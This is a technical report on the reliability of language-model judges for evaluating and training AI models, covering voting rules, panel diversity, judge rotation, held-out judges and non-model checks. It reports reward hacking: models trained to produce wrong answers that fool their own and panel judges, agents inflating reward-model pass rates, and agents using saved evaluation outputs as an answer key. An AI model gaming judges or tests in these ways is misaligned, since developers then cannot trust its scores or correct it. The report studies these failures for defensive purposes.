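| Judges fooled | Average score of the rival | Winner by average | Winner by majority vote | Winner by lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Tie | Honest | Honest |
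| 2 | 7 | Rival | Honest | Honest |
| 3 | 8 | Rival | Rival | Honest |
| 5 | 10 | Rival | Rival | Rival |

Taking the lowest score is the hardest rule to exploit, but it lets one mistaken judge reject a good answer. If five judges each accept 95% of good answers and their mistakes are independent, all five accept only 77%. The lowest score is also noisier than the average. With five independent judges, the typical error is 67% of a single judge's for the lowest score and 45% for the average.

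Majority voting among judges stretches the Elo scale without shrinking a shared bias relative to real differences in quality. Suppose each of five judges independently picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The majority then picks it 68% of the time, so the Elo advantage from length rises from 70 points to 133. A real advantage in quality would grow in the same way, because the vote removes noise from both.

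In Kohli's tests, a majority vote of all nine judges was about as accurate as the best single judge on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and less accurate on the other two (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). Picking the best judge after seeing the results overstates its accuracy, but by at most about two points, which is too little to explain the largest difference of 6.5 points. Methods that weight the judges by their accuracy recovered at most 11% of what the panel lost through shared errors.

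*SLMJury* (2026) found the same with small judges on right-or-wrong questions. The best of ten three-judge juries was 89.61% accurate, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, at three times the cost.

Which judges are on a panel matters more than the voting rule. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The swaps raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The removed models ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, but they mostly gave the same verdicts as one another. Their replacements ranked fifteenth or lower.

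None of these figures comes from candidates selected for scoring well with the panel. Afrin and Shihab tested that case by having five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems, and choosing by each answer's lowest score gave 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so both rules failed on most of those. The five reward models together beat a single reward model by 2.8 percentage points on average and overstated the quality of their choices less. However, the model that wrote the answers was very weak and got only 3% of its attempts right.

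### Which defences survived Zhou's tests?

Zhou's self-judging model, whose wrong answers became more convincing during training, provides a harder test. Zhou tried several defences against the same kind of answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, with no defence | 65% | 91% |
| A larger model from the same family | 57% | 77% |
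| Three model families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |
| The same three, also used as the training reward | 41% | 73% |
| The model itself, told to recompute the answer | – | 72% |
| The model itself, made to write its own answer first | – | 1.2% |
| The model itself, solving the problem without seeing the answer | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The unanimous panel is the strictest way to combine three verdicts, but it still accepted 55% of wrong answers in the run with the smallest increase and 65% on average over three runs. Of 255 wrong answers that all three judges accepted only after training, 117 had been rejected by all three before.

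Using the panel as the training reward made matters worse, because the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once. A larger model that was not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%, while true accuracy stayed the same. Training against a single judge from another model family helped somewhat, with a gap of 40 percentage points between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy, compared with 61 points when the model judged itself.

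Zhou proves that a sufficiently plausible wrong answer can get through any voting rule where an extra acceptance never counts against an answer, including an average, a majority vote and a unanimous panel. The proof assumes that every judge becomes more likely to accept an answer as it looks more plausible. A panel can stop such an answer only if at least one judge tests for something other than plausibility.

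The last two rows of the table do this. A judge that works out its own answer and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only on problems it gets wrong itself, which were about 7% of the total. The judge that Zhou only told to recompute accepted wrong answers at ten times that rate, so it must have been copying from the answer in front of it. Making it write down its own answer before comparing nearly eliminated the problem, even though it could still see the candidate's answer.

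Zhou also trained the model using rewards from the judge that solves problems without seeing the answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in three runs, but the model's accuracy didn't improve.

This defence requires a judge that can solve the task. When Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs, writing a solution first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 38 to 23 percentage points. It increased the overstatement of a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, from 59 to 64 points. The defence also requires answers that a program can compare exactly, so it doesn't work for essays.

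### Does rotating the judges help?

With rotation, the program picks one judge at random from a fixed set for each match. If the set has five judges, a candidate gains the same number of points on average as it would if all five voted and its result were the share of votes it received, because the average Elo change depends only on the average result.

Suppose matches rotate evenly among five judges, and a trick wins 90% of otherwise even matches with one judge but has no effect on the other four. Against equally good opponents, the candidate wins 58% overall, and its rating settles 56 points too high. With the weak judge alone, it would be 382 points too high. Averaging all five judges' verdicts in every match also inflates the rating by 56 points, with less noise per match, but it requires five times as many verdicts.

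Rotating judges slows the spread of such a trick but doesn't stop it. In the earlier example of a large pool, a trait that wins 60% of even matches spread from 1% of candidates to 29% in 20 generations. If only one of five rotating judges favours the trait, its share grows to about 2% after 20 generations and about a third after 100.

A new judge is harder to exploit at first because the candidates haven't yet adapted to its particular weaknesses. That advantage fades as selection continues, and it is small from the start if the new judge shares most of the old judges' errors, so replacing one frontier model with another may change little. Changing only the judge's instructions leaves the model's weaknesses in place. *AgentTune* (2026), a training toolkit for language-model agents, changes only the instructions, drawing the judge's prompt at random for every call.

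In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing rotation. They trained models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers against a list of criteria for each question. At every training step, they dropped a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, and they dropped the same ones for all the answers being compared. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that played no part in training, regularly scored the models' answers to separate questions.

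With all the criteria included, the largest model's score from the stronger judge on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. The drop was 18.0 points with 30% of the criteria missing and 16.4 with 50% missing. The average score late in training was 57.4 with half the criteria missing, compared with 50.4 with all of them. The gain was much smaller on medical questions, from 28.2 with all the criteria to 30.1 with half missing.

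The argument above implies that ignoring criteria at random shouldn't help, and Yang and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the average incentive, apart from a scale factor that their training method removes. They suggest that it helps by adding noise. The reward varies a lot for an answer that succeeds by satisfying one criterion, and less for an answer that is better on most criteria. Rotating judges might help in the same way, because the reward for a trick that fools only one of them would also vary a lot. But the experiment used one judge throughout and apparently one run per setting, and the scores still declined.

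### What can a held-out judge detect?

A held-out judge scores the same candidates as the training judge, but its scores don't affect which ones survive. Suppose a candidate beats its starting version in 76% of matches according to the training judge, a gain of 200 Elo points, but in only 53% of the same matches according to the held-out judge, a gain of about 21. With a few hundred matches, luck can't explain the difference, so most of the improvement is specific to the training judge.

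The developer has to compare the changes in the two scores, since one judge may simply be stricter than the other. *SeekJudge* (2026) shows how much this matters. It reports on agents that learned to use a computer, with a reward model scoring each attempt and a set of fixed rules checking it. Over 75 training steps, the pass rates changed as follows:

| Reward model | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise confirmed by the rules | Unconfirmed rise |
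|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

OS-Themis's pass rate was 16.9 points below the rules' at the start and 13.9 points below at the end, so the rules didn't confirm 3 points of its rise either. A developer who looked only at levels would miss this inflation, because OS-Themis was stricter than the rules throughout.

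A gap between the training judge's scores and a held-out judge's is good evidence of exploitation, but the lack of one is weak evidence against it. Some of the models that Liu and colleagues trained also got inflated scores from two judges that hadn't scored them during training. Scores from Zhou's larger model would also have shown a big improvement where there was none. Hossain and colleagues' figures suggest choosing a held-out judge whose errors differ from the training judge's, not just the strongest model available. That judge still has to be good enough to detect the problem.

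Cost is one reason not to train against the stronger judge. Yang and colleagues put the cost of their stronger judge at 20 times that of the training judge, so they used it only once every 20 steps.

A held-out judge, like a hidden anchor, gradually loses its value as developers act on its verdicts. In the medical run without missing criteria, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and later declined. A developer could avoid the decline by keeping the version from step 240. Choosing once among about 30 saved versions leaves little room to exploit the judge, although the 31.2% is probably slightly too high. If the developer instead uses the held-out judge to choose among new candidates in every generation, it becomes a second training judge.

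### Can a program ration the consultations?

Two methods from 2015 let developers consult held-out data many times without overfitting to it. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout stands between the developer and the data. The developer has an open set of questions and sends each candidate to a program that also has a hidden set:

1. The program compares the candidate's average score on the two sets.
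2. If the averages are close, it reports the open score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden questions.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer can't work out its exact value. With high probability, every reported score is close to the candidate's true average, even if each candidate depends on all the previous answers. The number of consultations can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, but the budget for cases of overfitting grows only roughly as the square of that size.

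Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It reports a new score only if the candidate beats the best previous score by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best, so participants learn nothing from small, lucky improvements. The Ladder guarantees that the reported best score is close to the true score of the best candidate so far, but it doesn't give an accurate score for every candidate. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of test questions, so halving it takes about eight times as many questions.

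Both methods assume that the hidden questions are independent random draws from a fixed source and that developers learn about them only through the program. They also require the score to be an average over questions, such as a win rate against one frozen anchor, so they don't apply to an Elo rating from a changing pool.

The reusable holdout and the Ladder protect against overfitting to the questions, but not against a biased judge. The "true" score they estimate is the average that the same judge would give over unlimited questions. If the judge scores long answers higher, it does so on the hidden questions too, so both methods would count the 70 points gained from length as real.

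Afrin and Shihab's limit on overstatement has a similar condition. The limit still applies when the optimiser bases new candidates on earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors on the new candidates are no more biased than before. An optimiser that learns to exploit the judge's errors breaks this condition.

Developers can also overfit when they adjust the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who tuned a judge's prompt on 15 directories until the judge agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, exact agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

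### Checks that need no language-model judge

Some checks avoid the shared weaknesses of language models altogether:

| Check | Main cost | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers | Writing the answer key; each check is then almost free | Maths, multiple choice, short facts | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer; open-ended work |
| Unit tests | Writing the tests and running the code | Programs with clear requirements | Behaviour that the tests never try |
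| Human audit of a sample | Minutes or hours of skilled time per output | Almost anything people can assess | Rare problems, and errors that also convince people |

In Zhou's coding experiment, unit tests caught many mistakes that panels of judges missed. Before any training, three judges unanimously accepted 16% of the programs that failed the unit tests. That is 2.4 times the rate expected if the judges made errors independently.

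Exact answers and tests require few enough resources to use on every candidate, so they can prevent exploitation as well as detect it. But a capable agent may find a way around them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes early runs in which agents had access to files that included saved outputs from previous evaluations, and used those outputs as an answer key. These checks therefore need an environment where the agent can't reach the answers.

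Partial checks can limit how much a candidate gains from a judge's mistake, even if they can't measure quality. *AgentTune* caps the judge's score at 0.2 if an answer has no words in common with the documents it should draw on. This blocks one crude failure with almost no extra computation, but a wrong answer can avoid the cap by repeating a few words from the documents.

For essays and advice, the main option is to have people read a sample. If a candidate's true win rate is 50%, 100 human comparisons measure it with a standard error of five percentage points, which is enough to cast doubt on a claimed 60%. At ten minutes per comparison, that takes about 17 hours. Finding rare faults requires a larger sample. A sample of 200 outputs has an 87% chance of including a fault that occurs in 1% of outputs, but only an 18% chance if the fault occurs in one output in a thousand.

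Language-model judges can reduce this work, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that limits the saving. If the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting its verdicts with human labels can at best halve the number of human labels needed. An audit that needs 400 human labels without the judge would still need at least 200 with it.

At least some of the outputs that people check should be chosen at random, because checking only those on which the judges disagree would miss the ones that fool every judge. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study in which Gleave and Irving used disagreement between reward models to choose which examples people should label. This worked no better than choosing at random.
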